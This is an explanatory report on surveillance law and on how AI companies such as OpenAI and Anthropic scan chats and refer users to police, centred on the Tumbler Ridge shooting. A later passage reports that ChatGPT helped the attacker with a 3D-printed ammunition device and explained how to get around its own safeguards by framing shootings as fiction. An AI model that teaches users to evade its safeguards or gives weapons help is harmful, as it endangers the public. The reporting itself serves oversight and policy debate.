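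In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on AI surveillance. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance, and the company refused to accept Pentagon terms that allowed "any lawful use". The Pentagon then moved to exclude Anthropic from defence contracts, Anthropic sued, and eight other companies reached agreements to supply AI for classified networks. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. But the department doesn't count buying commercial data as surveillance, so his assurance doesn't cover those purchases.

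### Section 702 and intercepted messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. It expired on 12 June 2026, but the collection continues because a court approved a year of surveillance in March, and such approvals last until their own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The current approval expires on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, the agencies would generally have to show a court probable cause for each target.

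Supporters in both parties want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. On 18 November it was still unsettled whether they would attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Supporters of Section 702 have a considerable case. According to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, as saying the country couldn't go without it for six months.

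The programme has also stopped an attack. In 2009 the National Security Agency was monitoring an email address that an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan used when it intercepted a message from someone in the United States urgently seeking advice on making explosives. The sender was Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, described the case in 2014. The search began with a known suspect, the courier, so it avoided most of the false alarms that come from searching everybody.

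Agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, and they also collect messages that Americans send to those targets. The FBI can then search the collected messages for Americans without a warrant, and it has abused that power. EPIC's *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026) lists improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, as well as for members of Congress and journalists.

Stricter rules helped reduce the FBI's searches for Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the FBI's count of these searches, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. The count rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, an increase the intelligence director's office called slight. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI refused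 to explain why. He gave no totals, so the number may still be small.

Courts disagree about whether such a search needs a warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in 2024 supported the view that it does, while the special court that oversees the programme has rejected that view.

Language models could make the official count of searches much less informative, because the count could fall while officials learned more about Americans. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the current rules apply when someone types a name, email address or other term that identifies an American, and that this leaves a record. If an officer asks a model who is organising a protest, the question contains no such term, but the model may name an American whose own messages never contain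 the word "protest".

The analysis describes similar problems with other safeguards. Reports replace Americans' names with labels such as "USP1", but a model may work out who the person is without the formal request an analyst would have to make. Agencies must usually delete unreviewed messages after five years, but a model could quickly generate reasons to keep millions of them. These arguments are about what models can do, and whether agencies already use them this way is secret.

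Another programme, under Executive Order 12333, has even fewer limits and permits bulk collection abroad without a particular target or court supervision. Just Security gives the example of the Bahamas, where the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call and kept the recordings for 30 days.

### What American law protects

The First Amendment gives speakers strong protection from punishment. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that the state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Four years later, the Court applied this test to a protester who had shouted about taking the street, and ruled that talk of illegal action at some indefinite future time wasn't enough.

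Threats have separate rules, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and some of them frightened her badly. The Court held that the state must prove recklessness, meaning that he knew others might well see his messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway. Proving that a reasonable person would have felt threatened isn't enough. The Court wanted to leave a margin for error so that fear of prosecution wouldn't silence lawful speakers.

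Under these decisions, the state almost certainly couldn't punish the novelist or the writer of the invented rant, who names no victim and urges nobody to act now. Prosecutors could use the market message as evidence of conspiracy if it belonged to a real plot, though the message itself would be neither incitement nor a threat. A language model can't settle these questions from the words alone, because the legal tests depend on what the speaker knew and what was about to happen.

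There is an exception for foreign terrorist organisations on the official US list. In 2010 the Court upheld a law that makes it a crime to give them training or expert advice, even in peaceful methods, which is one reason critics worry about new designations.

None of these decisions prevents officials from reading public posts, and police generally need no warrant to do so. The army surveillance programme that the Supreme Court declined to stop in 1972 had about 1,500 agents and files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's analysis of commercial data.

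The Privacy Act of 1974 looks like a more promising limit. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, except as part of authorised law enforcement. ICE instructs contractors in its documents to obey the act, according to Townhall. ICE would presumably argue that the exception covers its daily reports, though a list of people who criticised the agency is hard to describe as law enforcement.

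The Fourth Amendment traditionally gave little protection to records that a company holds about its customers, but the Supreme Court has extended its protection to some of them. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) requires a warrant before the government can force a phone company to hand over seven days of location records, and *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) extended the reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies argue that these rulings apply when they compel a company to hand over data, not when they buy it. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to end such purchases, but the Senate never took it up.

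A president can quickly undo a predecessor's executive rules. Biden issued safeguards for AI in national security in 2024, and Trump rescinded them in June 2026. The replacement policy requires that uses of AI respect civil liberties but leaves the details to a later framework.

### The European ban on predicting crime

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data, such as age, interests or movements, to evaluate somebody.

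The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. A police program that picked out young men by their age and Facebook likes would be illegal. A program that predicted crimes only from scores of how radical people sounded would very probably be illegal too. If police added a relevant fact, such as a purchase of explosive ingredients, the system would usually fall outside the ban and into the act's "high-risk" category, which carries duties such as testing and human oversight. One weak fact might be enough to change the category, and courts have not yet said how much it must contribute.

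The act also exempts systems that support a human's assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. This would let detectives use a language model to go through a suspect's messages after finding the nails and timers, but it wouldn't clearly let them use one to choose the suspect.

The act's largest gap is that it doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service in an EU country could therefore build something like the Israeli Security Agency's program without breaching the ban. European human rights law would still apply. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but only if an independent body authorises it and safeguards cover every stage.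 It found that Britain's earlier system had fallen short, partly because no independent body had approved the warrants.

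## How do AI companies look for planned violence in chats?

AI companies can see what people tell chatbots without intercepting messages or buying data, because every conversation passes through their computers. Provider monitoring is an AI company's scanning of its own users' conversations for misuse. If the company then reports a user to the police on its own initiative, that report is called a referral. It is unrelated to the Prevent referrals that British teachers make.

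OpenAI has published more about its process than its competitors, and also has the best-known failure. In June 2025 it banned a Canadian user who had been writing about gun violence, but decided not to tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people.

### From a conversation to the police

The process that OpenAI published in April 2026 starts with software, including classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models (language models that write out their working before they answer) and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it can recognise a known image of child abuse but not a newly written attack plan. OpenAI therefore relies mostly on classifiers and reasoning models to detect planned violence.

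When the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer reading, or decide that the user has broken the rules. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Most cases, including most bans for violence, end here, and nobody outside the company hears about them.

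A small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation. Staff judge the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

The novelist's question about the railway station might well trigger a flag, but a reviewer who could see her forty earlier messages about chapters and characters would probably dismiss it. The market message, on its own, gives the software little reason to flag it. Reviewers only read what the software has flagged, so they can remove false alarms but can't catch a plot that the software missed.

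The number of reviewers also limits how sensitive the software can be. OpenAI described its reviewers in 2025 as "a small team", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If the software flagged one in 100,000 of them each week, reviewers would have 8,000 cases. At ten minutes a case, that would be full-time work for about 33 people. Flagging one user in 1,000 would require about 3,300 reviewers.

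OpenAI doesn't publish how many conversations its software flags, how many of those flags reviewers uphold, how long a case takes to reach the police, or what the structured criteria are. When OpenAI first described the process in 2025, Futurism pointed out that someone could pose as another person and type threats into ChatGPT to get armed police sent to that person's home, which is known as swatting. OpenAI had not answered the site's questions when the article appeared.

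### What the other companies publish

Anthropic does not publish its procedure or criteria for calling the police. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company's policies set out what it may do but not who decides, how quickly, or what threshold applies.

Outsiders have had to piece the process together from police documents. According to an arrest report that Brinsa describes, a woman in Florida told Claude at 5:10 one Saturday morning that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a team of reviewers read them because they were so severe, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, which *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as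 a diary. The order of events matches OpenAI's process, but one case doesn't show whether Anthropic always works this way.

Anthropic publishes some numbers that OpenAI doesn't. This table shows what each company has made public, based on Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps from flag to police report | Published in outline | Not published |
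| Test for telling the police | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Not published |
| Reports to police about violence | More than 200, July to September 2026 | No total |
| Accounts banned for any reason, January to June 2026 | No total | 11.4 million |
| Bans reversed on appeal | No total | 42,000 of 398,000 appeals |
| Reports of child sexual abuse material and similar, January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 15,079 |

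Anthropic reversed just over a tenth of the bans that users appealed, one of the few published signs of how often any AI company makes mistakes. This is weak evidence about bans for violence, because the figure covers every kind of breach, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and the rest may have been guilty or may not have bothered.

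The last row shows that both companies can count their reports to outside bodies precisely. American law requires them to report child abuse material that they find, and they publish exact totals. They have no such general duty to report planned violence, for which OpenAI has published a round figure and Anthropic has published no figure.

Google and Meta have general rules that are older than their chatbots. Google tells users that it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Under its rules for Facebook and Instagram, Meta works with the police when there is a genuine risk of physical harm. Neither company appears to have published the steps it follows when a chatbot conversation turns violent, or how many such conversations it reports to the police. Meta has also released models that people can download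 and run on their own computers, and no company sees those conversations.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small, remote town in British Columbia. Over several days the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, but OpenAI banned the account.

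The company told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province of British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that management overruled it. That would be more damaging than a split among a dozen colleagues, because the review team's job was to judge such cases. No court has tested the claim.

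The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it didn't catch this user. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public.

The second account also contained troubling conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, read large parts of both accounts' histories and found talk of firearms and explosives, lengthy fantasies about mass killings and a wish for notoriety. ChatGPT sometimes refused to continue, but the user found ways around the refusals. Their last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about earlier shootings.

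On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old attacker killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home. The attacker then went to the local secondary school, killed five students and a member of staff, injured about 25 other people and died by suicide. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police in June. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026).

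OpenAI hasn't said whether its software ever flagged the second account, although Follman has asked. If the software didn't flag it, it missed material at least as alarming as what it had caught the previous summer, and OpenAI needs better detection. If it did, somebody dismissed the flag or never got to it, and OpenAI needs more reviewers or better ones.

Nobody can know whether a call from OpenAI to the police in June 2025 would have saved anyone. The police already knew the attacker. They had gone to the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. This probably strengthens the argument for calling, because the police hadn't seen the messages and OpenAI didn't know about the guns. Messages about gun violence are more worrying when they come from a house where officers have had to take guns away. The Wall Street Journal gave no dates for the visits,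 though, and if they all came after June, the police would have had less reason to act on a warning.

### The old test and the new one

At the time of the ban, OpenAI's stated threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to Newsday. O'Leary told the Canadian government that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in the account, so they didn't refer it.

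A test that looks for planning is useful because reviewers can point to concrete details, such as a target, a weapon and a date, that most novelists and angry people never supply in earnest. The financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT how he would kill his former girlfriend supplied nearly all of them. But somebody can write about killing for days without naming a place or a date, and would not meet the test however disturbing the messages were. This is a good reason to worry, since most of the plotters Rose and Morrison studied never shared details of their plans online.

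Under the new test, OpenAI's reviewers can refer a user who never mentions a target, means or timing if they see a potential risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

This statement is hard to reconcile with the policy, which still uses the word "imminent". The attack came eight months after the ban, so unless the user already had a plan in June and postponed it, no violence was imminent in the ordinary sense. Even a reviewer who knew all the facts would have had to conclude that. For O'Leary's statement to be true, "imminent" must now mean something closer to a serious chance that the person will become violent at some point. That may well be a better test, but users wouldn't guess it from the published policy.

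The timing of the change is also unclear. In the letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months" earlier, which suggests that at least part of the change came before the attack. But according to CP24 (2026), Eby said OpenAI had told his government that the police would have heard about the user if the new thresholds had been in place before the killings, which suggests that the change came afterwards. If the new test came first, OpenAI evidently didn't apply it to accounts it had already banned. Doing so would have taken little effort and, according to O'Leary's statement, would have led OpenAI to refer this user to the police.

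A looser test will flag more harmless people, because wishing to hurt somebody is common. Nearly 13% of the ordinary adults whom Clemmow and colleagues surveyed had expressed such a desire. Some people confide violent thoughts to a chatbot because the thoughts frighten them. Reviewers using the old test could set these users aside once it was clear that they had no plan, but now they have to judge what sort of person is writing. Eby objects to companies setting the threshold at all, and wants a national minimum standard for when they must report.

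### What one case can't show

OpenAI's software flagged the future Tumbler Ridge killer eight months before the attack, but that doesn't prove that the software works and only the managers failed. The value of a warning sign depends on how many harmless people also show it, and OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts it banned that year for similar messages whose owners never hurt anyone. If there were ten, the sign was very good and a dozen employees should not have needed to debate it. If there were 10,000, police acting on every one would have visited 10,000 harmless people to reach this one. Journalists, lawyers and ministers have studied this account because of what its owner did, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen the others.

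The employees who argued for a referral may have had better judgement than the managers who refused it, or they may have argued for many referrals and this was the one that turned out to matter. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right.

The company's later statements do allow a rough guess at how often such a flag would be correct. If OpenAI now refers every account as alarming as that one, it can't find more of them than it refers in total, which was a little over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 800 a year. If one of those 800 people would go on to commit a mass shooting, a flag would be poor grounds for an arrest, but far better than in the earlier national example, where one flag in 37,000 was correct. Most people would think it justified a phone call or a visit. The guess is weak because it assumes that OpenAI applies its new test consistently and takes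 its figure of one mass shooter a year from a single case.

It also doesn't cover attackers who used a chatbot without setting off the software. OpenAI could find some of them by checking the names of known attackers against its accounts, as it did after Tumbler Ridge. It could then publish how many of the attackers with accounts it had flagged before their attacks. That would be the first real measurement of sensitivity in this field, although it would miss attackers who used false details.

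### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI gave its first quarterly figure for law enforcement referrals on 30 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement had no breakdown by country or type of threat, no count of arrests or charges, no earlier quarter for comparison and no number of users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that it did not give the number of banned accounts.

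The rate per user has to use an older figure, Altman's 800 million weekly users from October 2025. With that many users, 200 referrals in a quarter come to 0.25 per million users, or about one per million over a year. The number of users has probably changed since then, but this makes little difference. The quarterly rate would be 0.2 per million with a billion users and 0.4 with 500 million.

That is about thirty times Sageman's rate for new jihadist attackers in the West, so if all the referrals concerned terrorism, nearly all of them would be mistaken. But they also cover people who threaten a relative or a former partner, and murder is far more common than terrorism. If ChatGPT's users killed at the world rate of about 55 murders a year per million people, they would commit about 44,000 murders a year, while OpenAI refers about 800 people. Even if every referral were correct, the company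 would report fewer than one murderer in fifty. Users are probably less violent than the world average, since many of the most violent places have poor internet access. But even at a tenth of the average rate, OpenAI would miss more than four in five murderers.

The process is therefore much narrower than its critics sometimes suggest, and an ordinary user's risk of a referral is very small. But the risk falls mainly on people who write about violence, and nobody has published how many of them intended to commit it.

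OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo points out that the company hasn't committed to including any particular measure, such as referrals by country or accounts banned. The most useful number would be the share of referred people whom the police found to be preparing an attack. OpenAI may not have it, because the police don't always tell a company what became of its referral.

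### What happened to people the companies reported

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support. One concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. In the other, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he isn't guilty.

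He was arrested 54 days before his release, on about 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began. The example may still be a good one, but it isn't among the 200 referrals it is used to illustrate.

The lawyer also says that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators are missing evidence they need. A chatbot often suggests where a conversation goes next, and a violent message could be an answer to a question in a role-playing game that the chatbot had proposed. The replies might equally make the client look worse.

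The Florida analyst's case is the strongest published argument for referral. Besides the plan itself, 박 reports that the analyst told ChatGPT he had sent his former girlfriend photographs of guns, so by his own account he had already begun to frighten her. He avoided prison, but he posted $100,000 bail and lost his job at an investment bank, and the court ordered two years of electronic monitoring on top of his probation. Whether he would have killed her is unknown. But even on the most charitable reading, he was recording where she went, and she had good reason to want the police to know.

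More is known about individual reports from Anthropic because journalists obtained police records. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises an investigation by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. Anthropic reported threats against its staff to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or customer support, and in each of those five cases the company gave the police identifying information about the user, such as a phone number or billing address.

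In June, a man in Oklahoma who couldn't get a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee found that the man had a violent criminal history and considered the threat credible, though he noted that the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man told the Standard that Anthropic had been right to report him, and he still uses Claude. In July, a user wrote that a bomb would reach the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported the threat the next day, and its analyst told the police that he didn't consider it credible because no attack had taken place.

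In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". He later said he had been joking. The Anthropic employee who spoke to the police wanted a record of the incident but wasn't worried for his own safety. The company didn't give officers a transcript, according to Common Dreams, so they couldn't judge the tone for themselves. By 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged the man.

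Brinsa reports that the user wrote his messages on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic called the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. The delay is hard to explain. It was far too long if staff believed him, and if they didn't, they gave the police the name of somebody they thought harmless. Staff may also not have read the flag until after the weekend, which would be a serious weakness in a system meant to stop imminent attacks. Anthropic told the Standard that its safeguards process had worked as intended.

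Anthropic doesn't seem to require a threat to be credible before reporting it, at least when the company itself is the target. It can reasonably defend this because threats against AI companies are sometimes real, and police can connect a doubtful threat with information that a company doesn't have. Days after the August messages, Anthropic's guards stopped a man in the lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But in these cases Anthropic was the alleged victim, judged the evidence itself and was the only one that held the full conversation.

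The American Prospect quotes Anthropic as saying that it also follows concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". The magazine reports that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company reported to the police. Tracking people over time presumably lets the company notice patterns that a single message wouldn't show. It hasn't published how many people it tracks or how it decides to stop tracking someone.

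### When the police ask first

Governments also ask AI companies for users' data, and people often confuse these requests with referrals. Police usually request data about someone they already suspect, and they need a subpoena or a warrant. In a referral, the company contacts the police first, and the user may be someone they have never heard of.

OpenAI reports the requests in three groups. The table combines its current totals with its more detailed report for the second half of 2025.

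| Type of request | Received, July to December 2025 | Data disclosed | Received, January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account details, such as name and payment records | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations and uploaded files | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |
| Total | 309 | 209 | 794 |

Requests rose to more than two and a half times their earlier level in six months. The totals exclude American national security demands, which the law allows OpenAI to report only as a range (0 to 249 for the second half of 2025).

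OpenAI turned down nine of the ten emergency requests for data in 2025. It discloses data in such cases only if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The company therefore seems willing to refuse police who claim urgency, though the report doesn't give the reasons for the refusals.

OpenAI now appears to refer users to the police more often than governments ask it for users' conversations. At its third-quarter rate, it would make more than 400 referrals in six months, nearly three times the 146 requests for content it received from all governments in the first half of 2026. The same person can appear in both counts, because officers who receive a referral may return with a warrant for the whole chat history.

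Users have more protection when the police request their data than when a company refers them to the police on its own initiative. Anthropic tells people when a government requests their data, unless the law forbids it or somebody is in imminent danger. OpenAI's published referral process includes no notice to the user, who may not find out until the police get in touch.

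## Is monitoring by an AI company a form of surveillance like the state's?

Critics of provider monitoring call it surveillance by another name. Their argument runs like this.

- An AI company systematically examines what people write in private.
- Its judgement can bring the police to somebody's door.
- People who use chatbots can't practically avoid it.
- Provider monitoring therefore carries the costs of surveillance, which are intrusion, false suspicion and lawful speech that people hold back.

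Defenders reply that users accept the terms, that a company can't arrest anybody, that it must stop its own product from helping killers, and that it refers very few people to the police. All of this is true, but the argument is only that the same kinds of harm follow, not that OpenAI is as dangerous as a secret police force. A reply therefore matters only as far as it reduces one of those harms.

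### Who is reading?

The claim about private expression is the easiest to defend. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, pointed out that regulating chatbots involves "much more intimate and private content" than earlier online safety bills, which mainly covered social media.

A defender can answer that software processing a message isn't the same as a person reading it. ChatGPT has to process every message to reply, and nobody at OpenAI need learn anything about a user whose messages aren't flagged. Email spam filters work similarly, and hardly anyone calls them surveillance. But a spam filter can only move a message to another folder, while monitoring software can send a conversation to a person who can call the police.

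People may also read chats for other reasons. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

The best reason for a company to monitor conversations is that its chatbot writes half of each one and, unlike a phone company, can help users with their plans. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised the attacker on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device. ChatGPT also reportedly explained how to get around its own safeguards by describing shootings as fiction. A company that never examined such conversations would struggle to find and fix these failures.

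This doesn't by itself justify calling the police. To stop ChatGPT from helping, OpenAI can make it refuse, interrupt the conversation or close the account, all without telling anyone outside the company. Calling the police protects other people from the user, whether or not the product helped. The Oklahoma man who threatened Anthropic over a refund wasn't asking Claude to help him, as far as the reports show. Reporting him may well have been right, but the reason was public safety, which is also the state's reason for surveillance.

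### A company can't arrest anyone

An AI company cannot arrest anyone, but it can report users to people who can. A Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported spent 54 days in custody. A bartender who overhears a threat can also call the police, and few people would call that spying, but a company that monitors all its users' conversations is more like a bartender who has put a microphone on every table.

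The company's private status also removes a protection, because constitutional limits on searches bind governments. *Bill C-34* (2026), a Canadian Department of Justice statement on how an online safety bill affects rights, describes the Canadian limit as protection from unreasonable intrusion "by the state". Police would normally need a warrant to demand a suspect's chats. A company doesn't need a judge's permission to read them, and if it sends them to the police, no judge considers the case before officers get the contents.

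The small number of referrals is a good response to concerns about false suspicion. OpenAI refers about one user per million a year, so even if every referral were a mistake, about 800 people a year would be wrongly referred worldwide. Gaggle's alerts, by comparison, covered a tenth of Vancouver's pupils. The low rate does less to reduce self-censorship, which depends on what people believe might happen. It doesn't reduce intrusion at all, because the software also examines people who are never referred. The company can also change the rate whenever it changes its test.

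### Accepting the terms

A copyright case shows that American courts can give weight to the fact that users chose to type their messages. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to newspapers suing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, citing an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. Judge Stein replied that ChatGPT's users, unlike people whose phones are tapped, "voluntarily submitted their communications", as The National Law Review reports.

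That distinction is sound but limited, because letting a company process a message isn't the same as letting it pass the message on. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the people whose chats the order covered.

Consent also requires users to know what they are agreeing to, and OpenAI's published policy doesn't make clear how loosely the company now interprets "imminent". A user also can't consent on behalf of the people he writes about, such as a sister whose breakdown he describes.

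Avoiding any one AI company is easier than critics suggest. OpenAI says that the Tumbler Ridge attacker disliked ChatGPT's newer, more cautious answers and wrote about moving to another AI model. The attacker's use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). People with the right equipment can also run a downloaded model at home. People whose employer or school chooses their chatbot have less freedom. Still, most people can give up chatbots if they must, whereas nobody can opt out of police surveillance.

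People planning attacks have the strongest reason to leave a monitored service despite the inconvenience, so monitoring could end up covering mostly people who plan nothing. No one has measured whether this is happening.

Critics currently have a strong argument that monitoring is intrusive, but a weaker one that it casts false suspicion on people, at least through police referrals. Nobody has the data to settle whether it leads to self-censorship.

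### Company and state compared

The table sets an AI company's monitoring beside what police and intelligence agencies do in a democracy such as the United States.

| | AI company | Police and intelligence agencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they can see | Private chats on the company's service | Public posts, reports from others, and private messages they can legally obtain |
| Who sets the threshold for action | The company | Legislatures, courts and official guidelines |
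| Notice and appeal | Appeal against a ban, but no published notice or appeal for a referral | Often none during an investigation; a defendant can contest the evidence in court |
| Independent oversight | No regulator reviews referrals | Courts, auditors, inspectors general and legislators, with large gaps for secret programmes |
| Reuse of the data | Court orders in unrelated cases, and whatever else the law and the company's terms allow | Sharing between agencies and later searches, within legal limits |

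An AI company can see more than the police normally could without a court's approval, but the state can do far more to the person being monitored. When the company refers someone to the police, the information it gained through that wider access can lead to an arrest.

The company compares worst with the state on oversight. The state's record is not reassuring, since the FBI improperly searched for thousands of political donors and ICE seems to have approved its own plan to monitor social media. But auditors were able to count 127,000 FBI assessments and work out how many led to further action. No outside body can do that for OpenAI's referrals, and the public learned of the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account from a newspaper. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) adds that the company's changes since then are voluntary, so it can reverse them.

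### When may a company tell the police?

In the US, the Stored Communications Act generally bars communications providers from disclosing what their customers write. Its emergency exception applies only if the provider believes the danger requires disclosure without delay.

Congress passed the act in 1986 with services such as email in mind, and it's unclear whether it covers a chatbot. An email company carries a message from one person to another, but a message to ChatGPT goes to OpenAI's own product. The act also allows disclosure if the recipient of a message consents. If OpenAI counts as the recipient, it can consent itself, and the emergency test hardly limits what it can disclose.

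Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, touched on the question on 3 December 2026 in lawsuits against OpenAI. The company had relied partly on the act in seeking to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat logs sealed. Bot Mutiny reports that she found OpenAI hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, or that the company couldn't consent to disclosure. That finding is narrower than a ruling that the act never covers chatbots. She ordered the release of court filings about the chats, with narrow redactions for weapons instructions and references to third parties.

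If the act does apply, some referrals fit its emergency exception poorly. The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025, and says it would now refer, doesn't seem to have involved that kind of emergency. Anthropic waited from a Friday to a Tuesday to report one threat, which also suggests there was no such emergency, although a separate exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property might cover threats against its offices.

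If the act doesn't apply, it wouldn't limit what companies may disclose voluntarily or what police may demand. Users would have to rely on the constitution, state privacy laws and the company's promises. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, reads the December ruling as confirming that a company can disclose chats at its "sole discretion". The ruling didn't go that far, and the claim wouldn't be true in Europe, where data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data.

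Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires, rather than just permits, hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety. These are services that store information at their users' request. A chatbot that saves conversations arguably hosts what its users typed, though the argument is weaker for its own replies. The company has to act only on what it knows, because the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor.

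### The therapist's duty to warn

The usual analogy for a legal duty in America is the therapist. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

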